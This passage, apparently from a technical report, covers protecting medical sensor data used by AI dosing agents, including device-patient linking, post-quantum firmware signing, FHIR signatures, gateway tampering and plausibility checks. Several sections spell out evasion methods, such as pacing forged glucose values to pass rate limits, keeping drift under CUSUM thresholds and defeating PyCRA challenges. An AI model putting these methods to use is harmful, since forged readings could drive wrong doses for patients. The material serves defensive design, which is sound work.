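Signal matching comes closest to testing whether the device is on the right body. A bedside monitor's heartbeat intervals should match those from a pulse sensor already known to be on the patient. A glucose trace doesn't show heartbeats, so a continuous glucose monitor would need an additional sensor. *Recognizing Whether Sensors Are on the Same Body* (Cornelius and Kotz, 2011) used accelerometers to compare the movements of sensors on people who were walking, with accuracies above 80%. The comparison would probably be harder for the many hospital patients who lie still.

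A test that is 80% accurate is not good enough for a routine alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 device-patient links are wrong, and the test is right 80% of the time for both wrong and correct links. It would flag 8 of the 10 wrong links and 198 of the 990 correct ones, so about 96% of its warnings would be false. A hospital could still use the test to choose which links to rescan before an agent makes a risky dose change.

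### A monitor moved to another bed

Suppose monitor M4 measures blood pressure for the patient in bed 12, who receives a drug that raises it. An AI agent adjusts the drug to keep the mean pressure above 65 mmHg. The times and values below are invented.

| Time | Event | What the chart for bed 12 shows |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A nurse scans M4 and the patient in bed 12 | 82 mmHg, correct |
| 14:20 | Staff move M4 to the patient in bed 15 without ending the link | 82 mmHg, now out of date |
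| 14:22 | M4 measures 54 mmHg in bed 15 | 54 mmHg, from the wrong patient |
| 14:23 | The agent proposes more of the drug for bed 12 | A dose increase that the patient does not need |
| 14:35 | A nurse scans M4 and the patient in bed 15 | No new readings |

At 14:22, M4's signature, counter, certificate and attestation are all valid, and the reading is seconds old. A fall from 82 to 54 is also plausible in someone ill enough to need the drug. Two patients are now at risk, because the low pressure of the patient in bed 15 is missing from that patient's chart.

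A rule that each device can have only one current patient would not close the old link until 14:35, twelve minutes after the agent's proposal. To prevent the error, the system has to suspend the link as soon as there is evidence of a move, such as a disconnected cuff, a power cut or a change in the location tag. Later readings should stay unassigned until someone confirms the patient. But if nurses must rescan the device every time a patient goes to the toilet, they will look for shortcuts. One compromise is to restore the link automatically after a brief disconnection if the location has not changed, but to require a new scan before an agent raises a dose.

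Staff can correct the chart without invalidating any signatures, because the signed message does not include the patient's name. They change the link record so that M4 is linked to bed 15 from 14:20, and the 54 mmHg reading moves to the right chart. The software must look up the patient by the time of measurement, because if it used the time of arrival, a reading taken in bed 12 at 14:05 but delayed until 15:00 would go to the patient in bed 15.

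### Devices that outlast their algorithms

A monitor bought in December 2026 and used for 15 years will still be running in 2041. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST plans to discourage older public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. These algorithms include RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that suit small sensors. The most sensitive US federal systems must have quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. These deadlines do not bind every hospital, and they may move earlier. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no dates.

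The main reason for these deadlines was that a quantum computer could break the older algorithms, but AI has added another. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a program's code will not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. A device maker cannot tell from the statement whether its own signature algorithm is affected.

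The new algorithms may eventually need replacing too. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum method for attacking the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA. At the key sizes in use, the method is much slower than existing attacks, but The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in this type of mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an earlier AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions, is an alternative to ML-DSA that does not depend on the same mathematics. MACs are less of a concern. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST does not require replacing shared-key methods with at least 128 bits of security.

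Forged firmware is more dangerous than forged readings because one false update could compromise every monitor of a model. Forgery can also make it impossible to change signature algorithms late. A monitor that checks updates with an elliptic-curve signature will accept the switch to ML-DSA only in an update signed with the old algorithm. Once attackers can forge those signatures, the monitor cannot distinguish the manufacturer's update from theirs. If the checking code is in permanent memory, even a genuine update cannot change it. Stern (2026), in slides on the algorithms for US national security systems, lists LMS and XMSS for firmware. Both are hash-based schemes that require the signer never to reuse a one-time key. A manufacturer that signs a few updates a year can keep track of used keys much more easily than a sensor that signs every minute.

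A device with replaceable algorithms needs several things from the start:

- a field in each message that identifies the signature algorithm
- a second firmware-checking key, for an algorithm based on different mathematics
- spare memory, processing power and battery capacity, partly because post-quantum signatures are larger
- a way to switch off the old algorithm permanently

Unless the old algorithm can be switched off, an attacker could keep using it after the manufacturer adds a better one. During the transition, a device can sign each reading with both algorithms, and a receiver that requires both signatures is safe as long as at least one algorithm remains secure.

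Few hospital devices seem ready for post-quantum cryptography. The security company Forescout examined more than 2.5 million devices on over 50 healthcare networks. Only 6% of connected medical devices used remote-access software capable of post-quantum protection, compared with 50% of ordinary IT devices, according to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026). Those figures concern remote access, not the signing of readings or firmware. Chase and colleagues point out that changing the cryptography on some implants would require a medical procedure, and that the change is unlikely to justify the risk to the patient. For an older bedside monitor, the hospital can isolate the device and have a gateway add a post-quantum signature to each reading. The signature protects the reading from the gateway onwards, but doesn't prove that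 the reading was genuine when it reached the gateway.

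## Keeping the proof intact through hospital systems

A hospital can protect a reading on its way to the agent by securing each connection it crosses, or by keeping the device's signature with the reading until the last system has checked it. Securing the connections is easier, because most software already supports TLS and the systems along the way can reformat the data freely. If the signature stays with the reading, the last system doesn't have to trust the ones before it, but ordinary processing can break the signature.

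### One attack under both designs

Suppose the 90 mg/dL reading travels from the bedside receiver to the gateway, then to the record, and then to the program that feeds the agent. The hospital uses mutual TLS on all three connections, and an attacker has malware on the gateway.

The gateway has to decrypt the reading to translate it into FHIR, and at that moment the malware replaces 90 with 270. The gateway then opens its own connection to the record, presents its genuine certificate and encrypts the 270. The record's checks pass because the message did come from the gateway and nobody has changed it since.

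| Point on the path | Value | Mutual TLS | Check of the sensor's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver to gateway | 90 | Passes | Passes |
| Inside the gateway | Changed to 270 | No check, because TLS covers only connections | No check |
| Gateway to record | 270 | Passes | Fails |
| Record to the agent's program | 270 | Passes | Fails |

The last column assumes that the sensor's 24-byte message and its signature stay with the reading. The malware can overwrite the value in that message but can't compute a matching signature.

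The malware could also leave the signed bytes alone and change only the value in the FHIR Observation. The signature would still be valid, so the program that checks it must also compare the Observation with the signed value. Or the malware could delete the signature and present the reading as one from a device that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the hospital needs a list of the devices that sign and must treat a missing signature from any of them as a failure.

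A hospital that uses travelling signatures should also keep mutual TLS, because signatures don't hide a patient's glucose readings from someone listening on the network. Signatures also don't stop the gateway from discarding a reading, although a gap in the counter would reveal the loss.

### What SDC, HL7 version 2 and FHIR provide

IEEE 11073 Service-oriented Device Connectivity (SDC) lets bedside devices from different manufacturers find each other and exchange live data. HL7 and IHE's *Service-oriented Device Point-of-care Interoperability (SDPi)* (2026) turns SDC into detailed product requirements, with separate profiles for secure connection, reporting, alerts and remote control. SDC secures its connections with TLS. In one requirement that HL7 and IHE quote, participants are advised but not obliged to use the highest TLS version. *Medical DPWS*, a paper on SDC's transport layer, describes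 additional safeguards such as sending data over two channels, but these are mainly for remote control.

SDC's protection ends where the data leaves the SDC network. HL7 and IHE define gateways from SDC to HL7 version 2 and to FHIR, and *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) connects SDC devices to agents. An attacker who compromised any of these gateways could carry out the attack described above. ISO/IEEE (2024) warn that implementing the SDC protocol is not enough to demonstrate the safety or security of functions that combine several devices.

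A manufacturer can add its own signature to the data, but other manufacturers' products may not be able to interpret it. According to the scope of IEEE 11073-40102, in the copy that BSI distributes, existing standards for personal and bedside devices rely on something else, such as a secure transport channel, to protect the exchange. Manufacturers then have to invent their own solutions, which makes it harder for devices to work together. IEEE 11073-40102 defines a common set of protections for the messages themselves.

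HL7 version 2 provides less protection because its usual transport, MLLP, only marks where each message starts and ends, so someone on the network can rewrite a laboratory result. A hospital can run MLLP inside mutual TLS and also put the signed original in an additional field, but staff have to set up every interface along the way to pass that field on. The anonymous *Healthcare / Clinical / Medical Informatics DSLs Family Index* estimates that almost every hospital feed for admissions, orders and results still used version 2 over MLLP in 2026.

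FHIR data normally travels over TLS, like other web traffic. Unlike HL7 version 2, FHIR has a standard place for a digital signature, and its draft Release 6 includes detailed rules for creating and checking one.

### How the draft FHIR signatures work

HL7's *Digital Signatures*, a page of the draft, allows both JSON and XML signatures. Most software uses JSON, and JSON signatures use the JSON Web Signature (JWS) format. A complete JWS has a header, the signed content and the signature, separated by dots. FHIR requires a detached JWS, which omits the content and leaves a header, two dots and a signature.

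The detached signature goes into a Provenance resource, a separate FHIR record of who or what created some data. The Provenance references the Observation as its target. The Observation stays in its ordinary form, so software that doesn't support signatures can still read it.

Because the content is missing from the JWS, the receiver has to rebuild it from the Observation, byte for byte. JSON allows many ways of writing the same data, so the signer and the receiver first convert it to one agreed form, a step called canonicalization. FHIR uses RFC 8785, which sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and fixes how to write each number. Both of these lines

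`{"value": 90.0, "unit": "mg/dL"}`

`{"unit":"mg/dL", "value":90}`

become

`{"unit":"mg/dL","value":90}`

To check a signed Observation, a program takes these steps:

1. Find the Provenance and extract the JWS.
2. Read the header, which must identify the signer's key and state the purpose of the signature. It also names the signature algorithm.
3. Convert the Observation to its canonical form and put the result back between the two dots.
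4. Verify the signature with the public key.
5. Check that the certificate is genuine, that its issuer has not revoked it, and that its owner is entitled to sign this kind of data.

The draft standardises the first four steps but leaves the fifth to local policy. For sensor 7F3, the hospital would have to decide which issuers to trust and how to match the name in the certificate to the Device resource for 7F3. HL7 acknowledges that this matching is awkward, because certificates seldom contain identifiers that FHIR systems use. Putting the device's serial number in both the certificate and the Device resource would help.

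The draft also recommends JAdES-B-LTA, a long-term signature profile that adds a timestamp, the certificate and its revocation status. A timestamp from an independent service exposes readings forged and backdated with a stolen key.

JSON canonicalization doesn't cover every change of format. *Document Signatures* points out that converting a resource from JSON to XML preserves its meaning but changes the bytes the signature covers. If a system on the path uses XML, the human-readable text in a resource may come back with different spacing, and the signature will fail verification. The draft has an alternative canonicalization for this case, but the signer has to choose it in advance.

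### Leaving out the parts that change

Hospital systems routinely add tags to a resource, record when they last updated it and regenerate its human-readable summary, which FHIR calls the narrative. Any of these changes invalidates a signature that covers the whole resource. The draft therefore lets the signer exclude some parts from the signature, which leaves them unprotected.

| Option | What the signature leaves out | What someone could change without breaking it |
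|---|---|---|
| No suffix | Nothing | Nothing in the resource |
| `#data` | The narrative | The summary, so that it gives 270 while the value field gives 90 |
| `#static` | The narrative and the metadata | The summary, or a tag that marks the reading as test data |
| `#narrative` | Everything except the identifier and the narrative | The value field |
| `#document` | The identifier and metadata of a Bundle (a group of resources) | That identifier and metadata |

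The `#data` and `#static` options create a particular risk for language models. A program that gives the agent the narrative instead of the value field would pass on the false 270 even though the signature is valid. The program should build its text only from fields that the signature covers.

### A signature that breaks when the server assigns an identifier

Suppose the gateway turns the 14:05 reading into an Observation and signs it with the `#static` option. The canonical form might look like this, although the real text would have no line breaks:

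```
{"code":{"text":"Glucose in tissue fluid"},
"device":{"reference":"Device/7F3"},
"effectiveDateTime":"2026-12-05T14:05:00Z",
"id":"temp-1042",
"resourceType":"Observation",
"status":"final",
"subject":{"reference":"Patient/12"},
"valueQuantity":{"unit":"mg/dL","value":90}}
```

The gateway sends the Observation to the record server as a new entry. Under FHIR's rules for creating resources, the server ignores the `id` it receives and assigns its own, say 88213. The agent's program later fetches the Observation and rebuilds the canonical text, which now contains `"id":"88213"`. The signature no longer verifies, although the patient, the time and the value are unchanged.

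The `#static` option doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the narrative and metadata out of the signed text but keeps the identifier. Leaving the identifier blank doesn't help either, because the server then adds one that wasn't in the signed text. HL7's *Artifact Signing*, a guide for signing clinical decision rules and similar documents, recommends `#static` for content that moves between servers, but its sample code also removes only the narrative and metadata. The signature would remain valid only if every server kept the original identifier.

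HL7 describes two remedies: signing the resource after the server has created it, and leaving the parts that the server changes out of the signature. A designer can also choose the identifier in advance or sign a whole Bundle.

| Remedy | How it works | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Sign afterwards | The server creates the Observation and returns it; the gateway checks it and signs it | The time before signing; a later copy on a server that assigns another identifier fails again |
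| Exclude the identifier | The signer and receiver agree on a custom canonicalization without it | Someone can store the same reading twice under different identifiers, and both copies verify |
| Choose the identifier | The gateway uses FHIR's update command, which can create a resource under a name the sender picks | The metadata and narrative, if the gateway uses `#static`; not every server allows this, and a second server may rename the resource |
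| Sign a document Bundle | The Observation stays inside a frozen Bundle, with its original identifier | The Bundle's own identifier and metadata, and any copy of the Observation that the server extracts |

Signing afterwards is safe only if the gateway compares the returned Observation with the one it sent. If a compromised server returned 270 and the gateway signed the Observation without checking it, the false value would have a valid signature. This remedy also requires a signer that can stay online until the server replies, which rules out most small sensors.

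The signature should cover the patient reference, even though servers often rewrite references to other resources. Otherwise, someone could change `Patient/12` to `Patient/15`, and the reading would still verify in the wrong chart. HL7 gives a similar warning about changed references. Signing the reference protects only the link, so someone could still edit the patient's details in the separate Patient resource.

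If the hospital controls the server, choosing the identifier in advance is probably the most practical remedy for a CGM that reports every five minutes. The gateway could build an identifier, such as `7F3-1042`, from the sensor's serial number and counter. A second copy would then have the same identifier as the first, which makes duplicates easy to find.

### Whether the rules are ready to use

FHIR Release 6 was still a draft in late 2026. HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* lists Release 5 as the current version and says at least one more ballot will follow. gematik's *FHIR R6 Workshop im Juni* (2026), notes from Germany's national digital health agency, puts the release at the end of 2027 or the start of 2028 at the earliest, after another ballot in 2027. But Health Samurai's *SQL on FHIR WG Meetings* (2026), September minutes from a working group, mentions a target of the first half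 of 2027. The later date seems more realistic because another ballot still has to be completed.

The signature rules have changed quickly. In an earlier draft of HL7's *Digital Signatures*, they were for trial use, at maturity level 1. The current draft labels them normative, which means they can still change until the ballot process is complete, but HL7 will not allow breaking changes after that. In the January 2026 version, a Provenance pointed to a signed Bundle by the Bundle's identifier. The current draft uses the fixed reference `#/` instead. HL7 also warns that its changes to canonicalization may break existing software, and it labels its own example of a signed Bundle as invalid for now.

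HL7's documents are not yet consistent. The draft requires software to encode the JWS a second time before storing it, but the example in HL7's guide omits the second encoding. The guide also still identifies a Bundle by its identifier. If one product followed the draft and another followed the guide, they could reject each other's signatures.

HL7's January text allows systems on versions earlier than Release 6 to adopt the new method of signing Bundles, so hospitals can use it without waiting for that release. This matters in Europe, where the planned European Health Data Space refers only to Release 4, according to gematik. Hospitals that adopt the rules early should record which draft they followed and test every pair of systems that will exchange signatures.

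### Is connection security enough?

HL7 considers signatures generally unnecessary when systems exchange data directly, because it expects the connection to guarantee integrity and authenticity. This is reasonable, since signatures require every device to handle keys, certificates and revocation checks, and harmless changes to the data can make verification fail. If a dosing program receives readings directly from a sensor over mutual TLS, a signature adds little at the moment of use.

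HL7 sees a need for signatures when content passes through several systems or when someone has to verify it after storage. A reading from bed 12 meets both conditions, so HL7's general position is a weak argument against signing it.

Suleder and Matysiak (2020), writing in *HL7 FHIR* for the German security company ERNW, argue, more pessimistically, that when many organisations exchange data, designers must assume that some of the systems involved are compromised. They worked out on paper how FHIR signatures would apply to a patient monitor with a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures heart rate and blood oxygen. They did not build the monitor, so the study provides no evidence about speed, cost or how often signatures would fail in use.

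In their design, a server accepts a new or changed resource only with a Provenance signed by every named participant, such as the monitor and its operator. The server also keeps every earlier version and logs each system that reads the data. If the hospital later discovers that a monitor was compromised, it can find all the readings the monitor produced and all the systems that may have used them. If an AI agent used those readings, the same records would show which of its doses need review. How to remove the false data without losing other people's legitimate changes remained an open question.

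Suleder and Matysiak found three gaps in Release 4 of the standard, and the current draft closes them to different degrees.

The first was that a signature did not identify what it covered. A Provenance could list several resources and contain several signatures, so with four resources and three signatures a program might have to try twelve combinations. The researchers wanted HL7 to add a target field to each signature. In the draft, the signature instead covers all the resources that the Provenance lists, in the order listed. This removes most of the ambiguity, but a program now needs every listed resource to check any one of them. A gateway that expects agents to check readings individually should create a separate Provenance for each reading.

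The Provenance itself also needs protection, because otherwise someone could change its record of which device or person took part. The draft lets a Provenance list itself as a target with the reference `#`, and the signature then covers everything in it except the signature. This rule appears among those for Bundles, so its use in a separate Provenance is less clear.

The remaining problem, the changing identifier, is still unsolved. Suleder and Matysiak suggested that the device create a random "business identifier", a second name that stays with a resource when it moves between servers. The Provenance can point to this name before the server assigns its own identifier, but the server's identifier still changes the signed text. They called this a partial solution. According to gematik, the deadline for requesting changes to the first version of Release 6 was 17 August 2026, so a complete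 fix may have to come from another specification.

The researchers also acknowledged that their requirements would take considerable effort to operate, mainly because of the keys and certificates. That effort is easier to justify for readings that can change a dose than for everything in the record. A hospital could start by applying the requirements to glucose, blood pressure and the other inputs its agents use, and rely on mutual TLS for the rest.

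### Converting, rounding and averaging signed readings

Hospital systems sometimes have to change a reading for legitimate reasons. If a hospital uses mmol/L and a sensor reports in another unit, the gateway has to convert the reading, and the sensor's signature does not cover the converted value. If the gateway replaced that signature with its own, every later system would have to trust the gateway's arithmetic.

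A better method is to keep the signed original and add a signed record of the conversion. The record contains:

- a hash of the original 24-byte message and its signature
- the calculation, which here divides by 18.016 and rounds to one decimal place, and the version of the software
- the result, 5.0 mmol/L
- the gateway's name and the time

The agent's program checks the sensor's signature on the 90 mg/dL reading and the gateway's signature on the record, then repeats the calculation. Since 90 / 18.016 is 4.996, the result should be 5.0 mmol/L. Malware on the gateway could report 15.0 mmol/L (270 mg/dL) and sign the false record with the gateway's key, but the repeated calculation would expose it. Keeping the original readings takes only about 25 kB a day for a CGM that reports every five minutes.

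In FHIR, the server can store the original bytes as one resource and the converted Observation as another, with a Provenance resource that lists the original as the Observation's source. The signature should also cover the Provenance resource, or someone could link the Observation to a different original.

Rounding discards information. A value of 5.0 mmol/L could represent about 89.2 to 91.0 mg/dL, while 5 mmol/L could represent about 81 to 99. FHIR distinguishes 5.0 from 5 for this reason, but RFC 8785 writes both as 5, so the signature can't show which one the gateway reported. Repeated conversions can also shift a value slightly. A reading of 91 mg/dL becomes 5.1 mmol/L, which converts back to 92 mg/dL. The difference is too small to matter for a dose, but the converted value would fail an exact comparison with the original. Each conversion should therefore start from the signed original.

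Averages are harder to check because they combine several readings. Suppose the sensor reports 100, 95, 90, 70, 60 and 65 mg/dL between 14:05 and 14:30, which average 80. A compromised gateway could leave out the last three readings and report 95, hiding the fall. The three readings it used would have valid signatures, and the arithmetic would be correct. To catch this, the signed record must state the period and list the counter of every reading. If the record lists only counters 1,042 to 1,044 for a period that should contain six readings, a program can detect that three are missing. Even the correct average of 80 conceals the reading of 60, so an agent that doses insulin should receive the individual values as well.

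Some calculations can't be repeated outside the gateway, for example because a manufacturer keeps its filtering method secret. The gateway's signature then shows which software produced the result, but not whether the result is right. The program can still compare the result with the signed original and reject it if the two differ by more than the filter should cause.

### Signing for devices that cannot

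Many monitors will never be able to sign their own readings, but a gateway can sign the data as soon as it arrives, before any translation. The signed message should include the exact bytes received, their arrival time, and the port or network address they came from. It should also state that the monitor did not authenticate itself, so that a later system doesn't mistake the gateway's signature for the monitor's.

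The signature shows what the gateway received. It does not cover the monitor, the connection between the monitor and the gateway, or anything the gateway does before signing. The closer the hospital places the signing equipment to the monitor, the shorter the unprotected connection. In McKee's experiment with the 2004 equipment, the false heart rate of 180 entered the data between the monitor and the central station. A gateway next to the central station would have signed that false rate. If a small adapter plugged into the monitor had signed the true heart rate first, the change on the network would have made the signature invalid.

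Adapters also limit the damage from a stolen key. An attacker who compromises a gateway that signs for 40 monitors can forge readings for 40 patients, while one who compromises an adapter can forge them for only one. But the hospital has to buy, certify and update 40 adapters, and an adapter still signs whatever the monitor sends.

The hospital can make the unprotected connection between monitor and gateway harder to reach. In Help Net Security's *If you can’t patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven recommends putting devices that can't be patched in their own network zones, allowing only the connections they need and blocking their USB ports. A gateway would then accept data from each monitor only through the port or address assigned to that monitor. An address is easy to imitate on a shared network, so a separate cable to each monitor gives better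 evidence of the source.

Preuveneers also no longer considers a patient's phone a trusted device, because of the other software running on it. A phone app can sign readings from an old glucose meter, just as a gateway signs for a monitor, but malware on the phone could change a reading before the app signs it. An agent should therefore give a reading signed by a phone less weight than one signed by the sensor, even though both signatures are valid.

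## Checking whether an authentic reading is believable

In November 2025, Abbott recalled glucose sensors that read falsely low because of a manufacturing fault, which no signature would have revealed. According to *FDA recall Z-1021-2026*, a copy of the regulator's record, the cause was a process that could let carbon build up in the sensor.

Abbott (2025) said that the faulty production line had supplied about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had probably expired or been used. By then, 736 severe adverse events had been reported worldwide, 57 of them in the US. All seven reported deaths were outside the US. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026, and places the recall in the most serious class. These reports don't prove that the sensor caused each injury, and they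 omit unreported cases.

A person who trusts a falsely low glucose reading may eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin, and an agent could make the same mistake by cutting the insulin dose. Slovenske novice's *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, relaying NBC News, describes a 71-year-old woman who went to emergency care several times because her sensor warned of low glucose. A finger-prick test at the hospital showed a normal level. Sensors can also read falsely high, and the FDA has described a separate recall of Libre 3 sensors for that error.

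### Limits on the value and its rate of change

The simplest plausibility check rejects values that a living body cannot produce. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026), a study of attack detection in patient monitoring, sets limits of 20 to 300 beats a minute for heart rate and 32.0 to 42.5 °C for body temperature. The limits have to be this wide because very ill patients reach extreme values. Such limits catch loose wires and unit errors, such as a glucose of 5 in a field that should hold mg/dL, but a careful forger can easily stay inside them.

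A rate limit rejects a reading that has changed too fast since the last accepted one. The software has to allow for the time between the two measurements, because a rise of 60 mg/dL is not believable in five minutes but is ordinary in the hour after a meal. An attacker can therefore get a false value accepted by sending it repeatedly until enough time has passed. Suppose the limit is 5 mg/dL a minute, the last accepted reading was 90 mg/dL, and the attacker keeps sending 270. The software rejects the forged readings at first but accepts them after 36 minutes, when the change of 180 mg/dL works out at exactly 5 mg/dL a minute. To prevent this, a designer can require a separate measurement before the software accepts a value it has been rejecting.

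The limit on change between samples must also suit the sampling rate. Hasan and colleagues let the heart rate change by up to 5 beats a minute between samples, but at 25 samples a second a forged rate could climb from 80 to 180 in 0.8 seconds without exceeding that limit.

Neither kind of limit would reliably catch a fault like Abbott's. A reading of 70 when the true value is 110 is within the normal range, and if the error is steady, the readings change no faster than accurate ones would.

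### Comparing independent sensors

A second sensor can expose a wrong reading that looks normal on its own. Many hospital patients have their heart rate measured both by ECG electrodes, which pick up the electrical signal that triggers each beat, and by a pulse oximeter, which shines light through a finger to detect the blood that each beat pushes into it. Software could flag the patient when the two rates differ by, for example, more than 10 beats a minute for 15 seconds. The delay helps avoid false alarms from movement, which often disturbs the oximeter for a few seconds.

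With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is wrong. A third source, such as a pressure line in an artery, often makes this clear. Both sensors may also be correct. In some heart rhythm disorders, weak beats show up on the ECG but produce no detectable pulse at the finger, and in one form of cardiac arrest the ECG looks orderly although the patient has no pulse.

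Comparing two sensors helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. Malware on a gateway that handles both signals can make them agree. Two glucose sensors from Abbott's faulty production line might both have read low, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

Measuring a different quantity in the same patient can also help. FDA (2026) authorised the first wearable that continuously measures both glucose and ketones, acids that build up when the body is short of insulin. If someone has been cutting insulin because of low glucose readings, rising ketones would be a reason to doubt those readings, although fasting also raises ketones. But a fault in the device's electronics could affect both measurements.

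### Testing a reading against a prediction

When there is no second sensor, software can predict what the reading should be and measure the gap, called the residual. It flags the reading if

|measured − predicted| > threshold

Suppose the patient in bed 12 has a steady glucose of 110 mg/dL at 10:00 and has eaten nothing. Half a unit of insulin will act over the next half hour. With a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, the model predicts a fall of 20 mg/dL, to 90 mg/dL at 10:30. The errors in earlier half-hour predictions for this patient had a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, so the designer sets the threshold at three times that, or 30 mg/dL.

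| Measured at 10:30 | Residual | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 96 mg/dL | 6 | Accepted |
| 118 mg/dL | 28 | Accepted |
| 270 mg/dL | 180 | Flagged |
| 55 mg/dL | 35 | Flagged |

A threshold also limits the harm from forgeries that pass. If the prediction of 90 is right, the highest false value that can pass is 120, an error of 30. A dose based on that value would take the patient to about 80 mg/dL instead of the target of 110.

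If prediction errors were normally distributed, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 0.3% of good readings, and a threshold of two would flag about 5%. In practice, large errors are more common because people eat snacks that nobody records. Detailed models of meals and insulin, such as the simulator Bird and colleagues used as their virtual patient, may predict better, but they also need an accurate record of what the patient ate.

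Most predictions start from the sensor's own earlier readings, which hides a constant error. For example, a sensor that always reads 40 mg/dL too low reports 70 at 10:00, when the true value is 110. The model predicts a drop of 20 by 10:30, to 50. At 10:30 the true value is 90 and the sensor reports 50, so the residual is zero.

### Why slow drift escapes

A false amount that grows slowly can also pass the check. In the gradual forgery described earlier, the true glucose stays at 90 mg/dL while the attacker adds another 1 mg/dL every minute for an hour. The model here predicts that each five-minute reading will equal the one before it.

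| Minutes since the start | Reported | Predicted from the previous reading | Residual | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 120 | 115 | 5 | 30 |
| 60 | 150 | 145 | 5 | 60 |

The residual never grows because each false reading becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Ordinary sensor noise can easily shift a reading by 5 mg/dL, so a threshold low enough to catch this attack would constantly trigger false alarms. A model that extrapolates the recent trend does even worse, since it soon predicts the rise.

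Predicting from an older reading can help, but predictions further ahead are less accurate. Just before the attack, the prediction for an hour later would still be 90 mg/dL, giving a residual of 60. If the errors in hour-ahead predictions have a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL, a threshold of three standard deviations is 75, and the attack still passes.

Another is to add up small residuals that point the same way, a method called CUSUM:

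Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + rₙ − k)

Here rₙ is the latest signed residual, k is an allowance for noise, and the software raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 3 and h = 20, each reading in the table adds 2 to S, so the alarm sounds at the eleventh reading. By then 55 minutes have passed and the reading is 55 mg/dL too high. An attacker who adds only 3 mg/dL per reading never sets off the alarm and reaches the same error of 60 mg/dL in 100 minutes. Lowering k would catch this attacker but also flag many real rises after meals.

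More generally, Hasan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an attacker who partly knows the system's model can steer the system with false data without triggering such alarms. An ageing sensor can drift in the same way, so even a drift that the software detects may not be an attack.

### False heart signals from radio interference

The checks so far apply to numbers the sensor has already produced. Some defences work earlier, where the physical signal enters the device.

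Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, tested whether radio interference could imitate a heartbeat. They connected an ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, and transmitted an electromagnetic signal shaped like a regular heartbeat. The leads picked up the signal, and the machine reported 66 beats a minute. The researchers had left two leads disconnected and placed them within 5 centimetres of the antenna, so the experiment is weak evidence that anyone could do this on a ward. It does show that a false value can look reassuring enough to pass a range check. A pulse oximeter on a real patient in this state would find no normal pulse.

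Foo Kune and colleagues also tested three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. In open air, interference stopped all four from pacing, and one defibrillator delivered a shock. The median distance at which pacing stopped reached between 0.68 and 1.57 metres, depending on the device. The range was much shorter in conditions more like those in the human body. When a device and its leads were fully submerged in salt water, the interference did not stop pacing. In a synthetic human body, it worked only within 8 centimetres of the leads. They concluded that there was no urgent risk to public health.

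They measured several defences:

- **Shielding.** A conductive coating on a webcam, even with large gaps, weakened the interference so much that an attacker would need 10,000 times the power.
- **Paired conductors.** Heart leads with two conductors let the device subtract interference that reaches both. This cut the false signal's power by a factor of about 1,000, but some still got through.
- **Filters.** These block frequencies that the sensor doesn't need. They cannot remove interference in the same frequency range as a heartbeat.
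- **A contamination measure.** The device compares the signal on its radio antenna with the level in a quiet place. In open air, pacing stopped once the ratio reached 2.1, so a device could treat that level as a warning.

A pacemaker can use the heart's own response to check whether a detected beat is believable. Heart muscle cannot contract again for about 200 milliseconds after a beat, so the pacemaker can send a small pulse as soon as it detects one and monitor the lead. If the lead picks up another beat within that time, the device should treat the signal as unreliable. The researchers tested this only on a simulated heart and called for further medical study.

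### Random challenges to the transducer

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin et al., 2016) presents PyCRA, a related method for active sensors, which send out light, sound or a magnetic field and measure what comes back. The sensor switches off its emitter at a random moment. Any signal that remains after its own has died away must come from another source.

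A real circuit takes time to fall silent, so PyCRA uses a model of the sensor to predict the fading signal ŷ. It averages the squared difference (y − ŷ)² between measurement and prediction over the silent period and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. An attacker may notice the silence and stop transmitting, but the attacker's equipment also needs time to shut down. In one example, PyCRA detected the attack even though the attacker's signal disappeared in 2 milliseconds and the sensor's own took 35.

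Shoukry and colleagues ran more than 30 detection experiments on a magnetic sensor that measures wheel speed. At 10,000 samples a second, PyCRA reliably detected attackers who needed 500 to 700 microseconds to shut down. At 30,000 samples a second, it could detect attackers who needed 100 to 200 microseconds. They argued that any practical attacker would be slower than this.

That argument did not hold for a medical device. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) added PyCRA to a drop counter like those in the infusion pumps that Park and colleagues had attacked. They then bypassed PyCRA completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. According to a course summary of *Sampling Race*, PyCRA's only secret is the timing of the emitter, so an attacker who reacts to the silence before the system can notice the false signal will pass the check. Faster sampling makes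 this harder, but attackers can use faster equipment too. Park and colleagues' proposal to switch off the drop counter's light at random has the same weakness.

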